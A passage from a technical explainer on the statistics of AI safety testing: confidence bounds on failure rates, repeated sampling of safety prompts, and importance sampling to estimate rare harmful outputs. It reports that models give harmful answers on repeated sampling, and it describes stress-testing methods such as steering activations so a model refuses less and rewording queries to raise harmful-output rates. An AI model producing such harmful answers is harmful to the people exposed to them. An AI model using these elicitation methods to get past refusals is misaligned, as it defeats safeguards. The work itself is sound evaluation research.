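Suppose a tester draws 20 samples from each of 500 random queries and finds no failures. A common mistake is to apply the rule of three to all 10,000 samples, which gives an upper bound on μ of 3/10,000 = 0.0003.

The rule bounds μ only if each sample comes from a new random query. A model that always fails on 0.5% of queries and never on the rest has a μ of 0.005, almost 17 times the supposed bound. But about 8% of the time, none of the 500 queries would come from that 0.5%, and the model would pass the test. A valid 95% bound can be wrong at most 5% of the time.

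To get a valid bound, count each query as one trial, and say that the trial fails if at least one of the query's m samples fails. The chance of this is R(m), by definition. The N queries are independent, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − R(m))^N. This is below 5% if R(m) is greater than about 3/N. A clean test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that

μ ≤ R(m) ≤ 3/N

The first inequality is the lower limit on R(k) from the previous section. In the example, both rates are at most 3/500 = 0.006, so the mistaken bound on μ was 20 times too low.

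The bound on μ doesn't depend on m and can't be improved without further assumptions. A model that always fails on 0.6% of queries has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 500 queries, whether the tester samples each query once or a thousand times.

Extra samples do improve the bound on the at-least-one rate. This table compares three clean tests. Where a bound covers more attempts per query than the test made, it uses the inequality from the previous section. For example, 100 attempts are five groups of 20, so R(100) ≤ 1 − (1 − R(20))^5.

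| Clean test | Bound on μ | Bound on R(20) | Bound on R(100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 queries, 1 sample each | 0.6% | 11.3% | 45% |
| 500 queries, 20 samples each | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 queries, 1 sample each | 0.03% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

With 10,000 samples, using a new query for each sample gives bounds on R(20) and R(100) as good as those from sampling 500 queries 20 times each, and a bound on μ that is 20 times tighter. It is also at least as likely to reveal a failure. Both tests would almost certainly reveal one in model A. For model B, the test with 500 queries would do so only 39% of the time, while the test with 10,000 queries almost certainly would. So the main reason to repeat queries when certifying these rates, as when estimating μ, is that new queries are scarce or expensive.

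### Using an assumed correlation

A tester who believes ρ is 0.5 might apply the rule of three to the effective sample size of about 950 and get a bound of 0.0032. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against using an effective sample size in an exact confidence interval, because the design effect describes variance and the interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval together with one from a model of the correlation, such as a beta distribution for p(x).

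The result depends heavily on the assumption. For the clean test of 500 queries with 20 samples each, the 95% bounds on μ are:

| Assumption about p(x) | Bound on μ |
|---|---|
| The same for every query | 0.0003 |
| A beta distribution with ρ = 0.5 | 0.0017 |
| Any distribution with ρ = 0.5 | 0.0030 |
| Any distribution | 0.0060 |

The bound of 0.0030 comes from the worst case for a ρ of 0.5, where a small share of queries fail about half the time and the rest never fail. Twenty samples from one of the failing queries would almost certainly include a failure. The clean test therefore limits the share of such queries to 0.6%, and μ to half of that. A beta distribution with the same ρ includes many queries with smaller failure probabilities. These add to the chance of seeing at least one failure, so a clean result puts a tighter limit on μ.

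The effective sample size gives a reasonable answer here, but only because we assumed a value for ρ. A test with no failures provides no evidence about ρ, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Correlations from a test that did produce failures may not help, because once developers fix those failures, the remaining ones could be of a different kind. Without good evidence about ρ, 3/N is the safer bound.

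Reports can also mix up queries and samples when some samples do fail. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for the chatbot Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. In four cases, the model's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, either in total or for each prompt, so a reader can't calculate μ. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

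### Tested queries and new queries

The 10,000 clean samples support an upper bound of 0.0003 on the average failure probability p(x) of the 500 queries in the test. If that average were above about 0.0003, the chance of drawing 10,000 clean samples would be below 5%, however the risk was spread among the 500 queries. The bound does not apply to queries outside the test.

This distinction is central to February 2026 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions like them "generalized accuracy". An estimate of benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the outputs are random, so its variance is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over the tested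 questions, divided by Nm. Sampling each question more times can make this variance as small as the tester likes. For generalized accuracy, differences between questions add uncertainty that repeated sampling doesn't remove.

Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they differ on other, similar questions. For the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the same pooled interval was about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set and half as wide as necessary for new problems.

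A fixed benchmark can show whether an update changed a model's behaviour on known cases. A safety claim about future users usually needs the generalized rate. It also needs test queries that resemble future ones, which no amount of sampling can guarantee. Kaur notes that finding no failures on one distribution does not limit the failure rate on another, unless there is reason to think the two are related.

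### Splitting a fixed budget between tasks and repeats

For a fixed benchmark, it can be best to repeat only some of the tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (September 2026). They used five recorded runs of each of 880 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and aimed to estimate the average success rate over all 4,400 runs from only 1,100 of them.

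In this method, the tester looks at one random run of every task, plus a second run for 220 random tasks. If the paired runs nearly always agree, the unseen runs probably agree with the seen ones too, so the confidence interval can be narrower. With only one run per task, the estimate may be exactly right, but the tester can't tell whether the other four runs would have given the same result.

The method gave narrower intervals than choosing 1,100 runs at random from the full set for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. But for AI agents that got up to two attempts at a task, its intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons. A version that skipped some LiveCodeBench tasks to allow more repeats gave intervals about 30% wider than random selection.

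This result is consistent with the advice to use one sample per query, because the method measures a fixed set of planned runs and its guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the method's efficiency doesn't guarantee safety or show that no failures occurred among the unseen runs.

### Multilevel statistical models

NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A typical version models the log-odds of each success probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), as the sum of a term for the AI model's ability and a term for the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates that distribution from the results.

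Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The added precision depends on extra assumptions, which a tester can partly check against the data.

The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, describes two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid, on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. Their performance was more consistent across repeats of a table question than across repeats of a logic question, but it varied more from one table question to another. So ρ was higher for the table questions, and repeating them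 would be less useful.

Evaluations often have more than two levels, such as samples within queries, queries within topics, and topics within broad subject areas. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that the UK AI Security Institute developed for such data, along with software for using it. The framework fits all the levels at once and combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the test. It produces a range of plausible values for each rate, so an evaluator can judge how likely a model is to have crossed a safety threshold. A single score of 24.9% or 25.1% gives little basis for that judgement when the threshold is 25%.

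The framework also shares information between groups, so if a topic has few results, its estimated rate moves towards the rates for similar topics. Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, while conventional tests need roughly 20 to 30 per group. Needing less data is useful for evaluating agents, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

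When failures are rare, a statistical model that shares information across topics can hide a problem. Suppose a generative model is safe on nine topics and dangerous on a tenth that has only a few test queries. Unless the data clearly show that the tenth is different, its estimated failure rate will move towards those of the safe topics. If the test finds no failures, the upper limit on μ depends largely on the prior and the assumed distribution of difficulty. An evaluator who uses such a statistical model for a safety claim should report how much the result changes under other reasonable assumptions, and give 3/N for comparison.

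### Queries that share a source

The 3/N bound assumes that the queries are independent, but many safety tests contain paraphrases of the same request or variants of one template. The design effect then applies at the template level, with m as the number of queries per template and ρ as the correlation between their outcomes. Kaur calculates that even a ρ of 0.1, with 25 queries per template, gives a design effect of 3.4, so the test is only as informative as one with 29% as many independent queries.

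Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results could predict this loss of precision. The test used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from a small number of code repositories. From ten random public submissions to the benchmark, Qiu predicted how much the score's standard deviation would grow if the same number of tasks came from fewer repositories. The median prediction for 119 other submissions was within 3% of the actual result, and three submissions worked almost as well as ten. Without a correction for the limited supply of repositories and tasks, the simple formula had errors of 25 to 35%.

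A safety test might find no failures in 500 queries built from 25 random templates, with 20 variants of each. In the worst case, all the variants of a template pass or fail together, so the test contains only 25 independent trials. If future users' queries come from a wider range of templates, the 95% upper bound on μ is then about 11%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent queries.

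## Finding and bounding the share of queries that sometimes fail

If a tester draws m samples for one query and none fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/m on that query's failure probability, p(x), or about 3% for 100 samples. A query that fails on average once in 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of producing no failures in 100 samples, and a 37% chance of producing none in the 10,000 samples per query that Angell and colleagues drew. A tester would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

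These bounds also hold for only one query at a time. Suppose a tester draws 300 samples for each of 3,000 queries and gives each query with no observed failures an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. If every query fails slightly more than 1% of the time, about 5% of them, or roughly 150, will show no failures and get a bound that is too low. A bound on the failure-prone share, q(τ), avoids this problem because it uses the results from all the queries together.

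### A certified bound on the failure-prone share

Let d be the chance that a query with a failure probability of exactly τ fails at least once in m samples:

d = 1 − (1 − τ)^m

As in the earlier table of limits, q(τ) is at most R(m)/d, where R(m) is the chance that a random query shows a failure. If the test gives a certified upper bound u on R(m), then

q(τ) ≤ u/d

The confidence level is the same as for u, because d is an exact calculation with no sampling error.

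For example, suppose we sample 3,000 random queries 300 times each and see no failures. The rule of three gives u = 3/3,000 = 0.001. For τ = 0.01, d is 1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951, so q(0.01) is at most 0.001/0.951 = 0.00105. At 95% confidence, at most about one query in 950 fails more than 1% of the time. If five of the 3,000 queries had shown a failure, u would be 0.0035 and the bound on q(0.01) would be 0.0037.

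The bound weakens as the threshold τ falls, slowly at first and then quickly as τ approaches 1/m, which is 0.0033 here. The table compares this test with one that also uses 900,000 samples but takes each from a different query. Neither test has a failure.

| Threshold τ | d for 300 samples | Bound on q(τ): 3,000 queries, 300 samples each | Bound on q(τ): 900,000 queries, 1 sample each |
|---|---|---|---|
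| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.10% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 95.1% | 0.105% | 0.033% |
| 0.001 | 25.9% | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.00001 | 0.3% | 33% | 33% |

When τ is far below 1/m, d is close to mτ, and the bound is close to 3/(Nmτ). It then depends only on the total number of samples, so the two tests give nearly the same result. At high thresholds, the number of queries matters more, because more samples per query can't bring the bound below 3/N, which is 0.1% for 3,000 queries.

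The bound can be much too high if many queries fail at rates below τ. With 300 samples per query, model A, which fails 0.1% of the time on every query, would fail at least once on about 26% of queries. The formula would then give a bound of about 29% on q(0.01), although the true value is zero. A tester can get a tighter bound by counting only queries with at least three failures and setting d to the chance that a query with p(x) = 0.01 fails at least three times, which is 58%. Model A would fail at least three times on about 11 of 3,000 queries, which gives a bound of about 1%. The tester has to choose this cut-off before seeing the results.

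False alarms by the grader make the bound higher than necessary but still valid, while missed failures can make it too low. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, it detects a failure in only 0.5% of samples from a query with p(x) = 0.01. That lowers d to 78%, and correcting for this raises the bound in the example from 0.105% to 0.13%. This correction doesn't work for a kind of failure that the grader always misses.

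### What the observed failure fractions reveal

A tester can't reliably skip the bound and read q(τ) off a histogram of the fraction of samples that failed for each query, because the histogram mixes real differences between queries with chance. With five samples per query, every fraction is a multiple of 0.2, whatever the true probabilities are. Even with 300 samples per query, the fractions for model A would vary, although all its queries have the same failure probability.

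*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the problem with a large set of coins, each tossed twice. A quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half give one of each. Almost all of the coins must be nearly fair, because the average chance of heads is one half, and if the coins differed much from one another, more than half of them would give two matching results. A histogram of the results would wrongly suggest that many coins always land the same way.

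The share of queries that fail on both of two samples estimates E[p(x)²], which is larger when the risk is concentrated on fewer queries. If a tester samples each of a million queries twice, about one query will fail both times under model A and about 1,000 will under model B.

With m samples per query, a tester can estimate the first m moments of the distribution of p(x), which are the averages of p(x)^k for k from 1 to m. If a query fails c times, C(c, k)/C(m, k) is an unbiased estimate of its p(x)^k. Tian and colleagues average these estimates over all queries, then search for a distribution whose moments match these averages as closely as possible.

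One test of the method used data from about 8,000 litters of dogs to find out whether some litters have a higher chance of producing males than others. The first two moments of that chance were about 0.497 and 0.249. Since 0.497² is 0.247, there was little room for variation between litters, and the result was indistinguishable from every litter having the same chance.

Tian and colleagues measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move along the scale from 0 to 1 to turn one distribution into another. With m samples per query, the histogram's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, however many queries the tester adds. The moment method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/m if there are enough queries. This is the best possible rate, because the results depend only on the first m moments of the distribution, and quite different distributions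 can share those. For any method, there is some distribution for which the expected error is more than 1/(4m).

The moment method needs a very large number of queries unless m is small, because high moments are hard to estimate. Maximum likelihood instead picks the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that it matches the best possible rate for small m and still works well for larger m. The answer may not be unique, because many distributions can fit the same counts equally well.

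These results are less helpful for rare failures. A model that never fails and a model that fails once in 10,000 samples on every query are 0.0001 apart in earth mover's distance, but over 10,000 attempts per query the second has an at-least-one rate of 63%. An error in the recovered distribution can change R(k) by up to k times its size. At m = 100, the worst-case error is at least 0.0025, so the guarantee gives no useful bound on R(1000). A tester can use the recovered distribution to describe how the rates of common failures vary between queries, but should use the certified bound for safety claims about rare ones.

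### How results change with depth and temperature

Several 2026 studies examined the effect of taking more samples per safety prompt. One of them, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), tested four language models on prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. With three samples per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had no failures. The paper reports that the estimated failure probability rose with more samples and, for most prompts, stabilized only after about 20 to 50. It concludes that tests with few samples per prompt systematically underestimate the risk.

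That conclusion is right for the share of queries that ever fail, but not for the per-sample failure rate, μ. The fraction of samples that fail is an unbiased estimate of μ at any depth, so it does not tend to rise as depth increases. An estimate for one query can also look settled too early. A query with a p(x) of 0.001 has a 95% chance of producing 50 samples without a failure, so its estimated rate would usually stay at zero throughout.

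*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, September 2026) provides much clearer data on sampling depth. It reports results for 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts, sampled at a temperature of 0.2, first five times each and then 150 times each in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that failed, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
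| Samples that failed, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 samples | 771 (13.5%) | 84 (1.5%) |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 samples | 1,554 (27.3%) | 290 (5.1%) |

The per-sample rate hardly changed, while the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. The risk still varied greatly between prompts. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, about 32% would have failed at least once in five samples, and nearly all would have failed at least once in 150.

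Temperature had little effect on the failure rates of most models, and the direction of the effect varied. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), a fuller account of the four-model study, reports a preliminary test in which Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In the main comparison, as temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the rates for Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4o were fairly stable, while the rate for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% to about 3%.

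The definition of failure probably matters for that last result. At temperature 0, most of the failures from GPT-OSS were incoherent text, so the drop could reflect fewer broken outputs and not safer behaviour. The choice of definition also changes the comparison between models, as these rates for 90 prompts at temperature 0 show:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
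| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma's rate is 11 times that of GPT-OSS under the middle definition, but only 2.5 times under the broadest. The middle definition counts even a harmless reply to a harmful request as a failure if it doesn't explicitly refuse.

### Choosing which clean queries to sample again

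Sampling every query 150 times takes a lot of compute, and most of the samples go to queries that never fail. Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether a first pass with few samples could show which prompts needed more. After five samples per prompt, Qwen had no failures on 4,923 prompts, but 790 of these (16.0%) failed in the deeper run. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 such prompts (3.8%) did. The researchers call these hidden failures.

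Their method describes each prompt with 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and 35 simple features of its text, such as length and readability. A classifier made of small decision trees then learns from the first-pass results which kinds of prompt tend to fail. They score each prompt with a version of the classifier trained without that prompt or any others with the same intent. They then set aside the prompts that have already failed, rank the rest by score, and take more samples for those at the top.

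For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth (40.8%) had hidden failures, which is 2.54 times the rate for all clean prompts. At 150 samples per prompt, the follow-up used about 370 samples for each failing prompt it found, compared with about 930 for prompts chosen at random. The improvement for Gemma was smaller, at 1.87 times (95% interval 1.34 to 2.36).

A much simpler method, which ranked each clean prompt by its similarity to the five failed prompts closest to it, worked almost as well. It did 2.40 times as well as random ordering for Qwen and 1.68 times as well for Gemma. Putting the longest prompts first helped for Gemma (1.64 times) but was worse than random for Qwen (0.82 times). A smaller test on another benchmark, StrongREJECT, had too few hidden failures to add much. One condition had only two, and the method found one of them.

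Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors. When one of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, 19% of the responses the grader had flagged were not failures. Because the same grader labelled both runs, the classifier may also have partly learned which prompts lead the grader to make mistakes.

Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't establish that a prompt is safe. The nine tenths of the clean Qwen prompts that weren't selected still contained 589 of the 790 hidden failures. The failure rate among the selected prompts also doesn't estimate the rate among all prompts, because the method deliberately selects risky ones.

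A tester can still combine this kind of search with a certified bound. One way is to draw m samples from every randomly chosen query, calculate the bound from those samples alone, and then use any remaining budget to draw more samples from the suspicious queries. Failures in the extra samples help developers find what to fix. Once developers change the model, the bound no longer applies, and the tester needs to run a new test, preferably with new queries.

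### Counting queries above a threshold

A tester may want to know how many queries in a fixed benchmark have a p(x) above τ, rather than find as many failing queries as possible. The most useful queries to sample again are then those whose p(x) could still be on either side of τ. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks these queries one sample at a time. It counts the prompts on which the desired behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, has a probability above some threshold. A refusal probability above 0.95 is the same as a p(x) below 0.05, so the share of prompts that remain is the benchmark's q(0.05).

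The method represents the tester's belief about each prompt's refusal probability as a beta distribution, which it updates after each sample. In the sequential experiments, every prompt starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. The tester uses the updated distribution to calculate the probability that the prompt's refusal probability is above the threshold. Adding these results over all prompts gives the expected number of prompts above the threshold.

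Suppose the threshold is a refusal rate of 0.95. After five refusals in five samples, a prompt has a 54% probability of being above the threshold. The probability is 85% after 20 refusals in 20 samples, and 8% after four refusals in five. A prompt with probability g adds g(1 − g) to the variance of the number of prompts above the threshold, so the 54% prompt adds the most of these three. For each prompt, the method calculates how much one more sample would reduce this variance on average, then samples the prompt with the largest expected reduction.

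Kher and colleagues compared this method with sampling all the prompts in turn. They used two sets of tasks for AI agents, 15 simulated household chores and 27 questions that required web searches. On these sets, their method needed 43–44% fewer samples to estimate how many tasks had a success rate above 0.9. The agent answered 17 of the web questions correctly in a single run, but repeated sampling showed that only about six had a success rate above 0.9.

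These savings describe how quickly the method approaches the answer it would give after using all the stored samples, and that answer may be wrong. By this measure, after an average of 10 samples per task, sampling in turn had at least three times the method's error. When the researchers instead compared both methods with a simple count based on each task's observed success rate, the error from sampling in turn was only 2% larger than the method's for the chores and 11% larger for the web questions. They point out that this count is noisy because it uses only 20 samples per task.

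The method saved no samples in the case most like a safety test, which used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and a threshold of 0.95. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all of the requests almost every time. Nearly every prompt needed many samples to confirm that its refusal rate was above the threshold, so there was little basis for sampling one prompt over another. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, a few refusals were enough to classify most prompts, and the method saved 54–84% of the samples.

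The starting distribution also has a large effect when failures are rare. After an average of five samples per JailbreakBench prompt, the average error in the estimated count was about 70 prompts out of 100 higher with the worst of five starting distributions than with the best. The method treats prompts as independent, so seeing no failures on one prompt doesn't change what the tester believes about the others.

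In the earlier example of 3,000 queries with 300 clean samples each, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) starting distribution would give each query a 44% probability of having p(x) above 0.001. The expected share of such queries would therefore also be 44%, while the certified bound is 0.39%. Adding more clean queries would lower the certified bound but leave the 44% unchanged. Kher and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which share information between prompts, as a future improvement.

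## Measuring very small failure probabilities with fewer samples

The simplest estimate of a query's failure probability is the share of its samples that fail. With n samples and a true probability p, this estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

1/√(np)

The expected number of failures is np, so precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 100,000 samples if p is 0.001 and 10 million if p is 0.00001. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a probability of 10⁻⁹ would require about 100 billion samples. Showing only that p is below some limit takes 3/p samples without a failure, by the rule of three, compared with 100/p to estimate p itself.

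A tester can reduce the cost by making failures more common during the test and then correcting for the change.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from a second distribution, the *proposal*, which produces failures more often than the original model does. Each failing output y then gets a weight:

w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)

P(y) is the probability that the original model produces y, and Q(y) is the probability that the proposal does. The estimate is the sum of the failing samples' weights, divided by the total number of samples.

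This estimate is unbiased. The proposal produces a failing output y with probability Q(y), and each occurrence counts as P(y)/Q(y) failures, so y contributes P(y) on average, the same as in plain sampling. Summing P(y) over all failing outputs gives the original failure probability.

For example, suppose a model fails on a query once in 10,000 samples, and the proposal makes every failing output 5,000 times as likely. The proposal then fails half the time, and each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. If 500 of 1,000 samples fail, the estimate is 500 × (1/5,000)/1,000 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 10 million samples to match that precision, and 1,000 plain samples would contain no failures 90% of the time.

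### Uneven weights and missed failures

In practice, proposals raise some failures' probabilities much more than others. Suppose half of the failures in the example are direct harmful answers, and the other half open with a refusal and then comply. The tester uses a proposal that rarely refuses. It gives a direct harmful answer in half of its samples, but refuses and then complies in only one in a million.

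In 1,000 samples, the tester will almost always see about 500 direct answers and none that refuse and then comply. The estimate will be about 0.00005, which is half the true value, yet the calculated error will be only about 3% if the direct answers have equal weights. In about one of every 1,000 tests, an answer that refuses and then complies will appear, and its weight of 50 will raise the estimate to about 0.05, which is 500 times the true value. The estimates therefore average to the true value over many tests, even though almost every one of them is badly wrong.

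Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate, relative to p², into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of failing outputs. D is 0 if it raises them all by the same factor. In the example with two kinds of failure, D is about 125,000, and the variance is 25 times that of plain sampling. This problem usually won't be visible in the samples, because D is large precisely when the proposal rarely produces some important failures.

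Long outputs make it harder to keep the weights even, because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each of 500 tokens 1.01 times the probability that the proposal does, the output's weight is about 145.

If the proposal can't produce some failures, the estimate is biased, because it leaves those failures out no matter how many samples the tester draws.

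### Using an altered copy of the model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful queries from their repeated-sampling experiment. Besides the large rise for Llama-3.1-8B in that experiment, the share of queries with a harmful output rose from 16.6% with greedy decoding to 99.5% after 10,000 samples for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query.

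For each model, the researchers built a proposal by altering the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so that it refused less often. They then made two adjustments to keep the proposal close to the original model:

- At each token, they mixed the altered model's probabilities with the original model's. If the original has a share α in the mixture, the ratio for a single token can't exceed 1/α.
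- After a set number of tokens, they let the original model write the rest of the output. Those later tokens have a ratio of 1 and don't affect the weight.

The mixture ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can, so the estimate is unbiased. But the limit on the weight applies to each token separately, so with α = 0.5, the weight for ten tokens can still reach 1,024.

The researchers used 10% of the queries to choose the settings, then used the same proposal for every query. Estimates from this proposal matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. The researchers also tested for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading queries for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size,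 and its advantage was largest where failures were rarest.

The evidence for accuracy is weaker at the lowest probabilities. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per query, and the comparison left out queries with no failures in those samples. A query with a p(x) of 0.0001 has a 37% chance of being left out. If it stays in, its reference value averages about 0.00016, which is too high. The study also reports some estimates far below 0.0001, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 plain samples are too few to check.

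The method also inherits the grader's errors, because it estimates the chance that the grader flags an output. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 refusals, a perfect estimate for a query that the model nearly always refuses would be at least about 0.0001, even if p(x) were 10⁻⁶. The tester also needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn queries and models that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

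### Rewording a query

Because the method needs fewer samples, Angell and colleagues could test how much p(x) depends on a query's wording. They asked another language model, Grok-3, for 25 rewrites of each query. It refused for four queries, leaving 309. The rewrites were meant to keep each query's meaning, not to get around the tested model's safeguards.

Rewording a question often changed the estimated probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful rewrite. The estimate for the original wording is too small to check against the plain samples, but even if the true value were 0.0001, the rewrite would have raised it 2,800-fold.

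The highest of 25 estimates could be high partly by luck. As a check, the researchers drew 100 plain samples for each wording on a subset of 100 queries:

| Model | Queries with a harmful output, original wording | Queries with a harmful output, most harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Much of the effect is therefore real. A precise estimate of p(x) applies only to one exact wording, so a tester who wants to know the risk from a type of request must also sample different wordings.

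Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest p(x) among new queries. If a share q(τ) of queries has a failure probability above τ, the chance that n new queries include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q(τ))^n. When q(τ) is 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 queries. They estimated q(τ) from 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and the predictions were close to the results for the other 70%.

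Because the split was random, rewrites of the same query almost always fell on both sides of it, so the test used new wordings of familiar requests rather than new requests. The method also assigns zero probability to exceeding the highest estimate in the test set. Forecasting higher values requires extreme-value methods, which extrapolate from the highest observed values.

### Other ways to reach rare outputs

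*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each sample by changing the previous one. The method cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours texts with extreme scores. It repeats this process with different strengths of preference for extreme scores, then combines and reweights the results to recover the original distribution.

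The method was tested on a small model trained to write children's stories, with the aim of finding stories that were unusually hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, it measured scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could reach. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably accurate only to the order of magnitude.

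The method needs only the model's outputs, so in principle a tester could use it through a provider's ordinary interface. It also needs a score for how close a text is to failing, not just a yes-or-no verdict. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found none of them.

Yang and colleagues' own method trains an altered copy of the model to produce the target event more often, while penalizing it for departing from the original. They tested the method mainly on harmless events, such as whether a particular token appears in a text of up to 50 tokens, because they could calculate accurate reference probabilities for these. For token events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates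 for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

This helps decide whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in a billion. But the researchers knew which token to make more likely, and a tester looking for harmful behaviour may not have such a clear target.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample every token from the original model, so they need no separate proposal distribution. They generate many outputs in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely each seems to fail. They then copy texts in groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped.

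The savings were small. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best version needed a little under half as many samples as plain sampling, while a version that grouped texts only by their toxicity scores needed more than twice as many. Liu and colleagues also report that their method had smaller errors than Angell and colleagues' method on harmful requests. For requests about illegal goods, where the reference rate was 0.25%, their method averaged 0.31% over five runs of 1,024 samples and the older one averaged 0.57%. Failures at that rate aren't very rare, though, and the average of five plain sampling runs of the same size would typically be off by about 28% of the true rate.

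### Sampling risky inputs

The same approach works for inputs. The tester samples risky queries more often than they occur in the real distribution, then reweights the results to estimate the average failure rate, μ.

An early study of this kind, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), estimated how often random inputs would lead small language models to choose a particular next token. The models used greedy decoding, so each input either always produced the token or never did. The probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers allowed each method 65,536 model runs and obtained reference values from about 4.3 billion runs.

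Importance sampling gave the best results. Activation extrapolation was less accurate, but still better than plain sampling. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or token scores and uses it to estimate the chance of values too extreme to have appeared in the sample.

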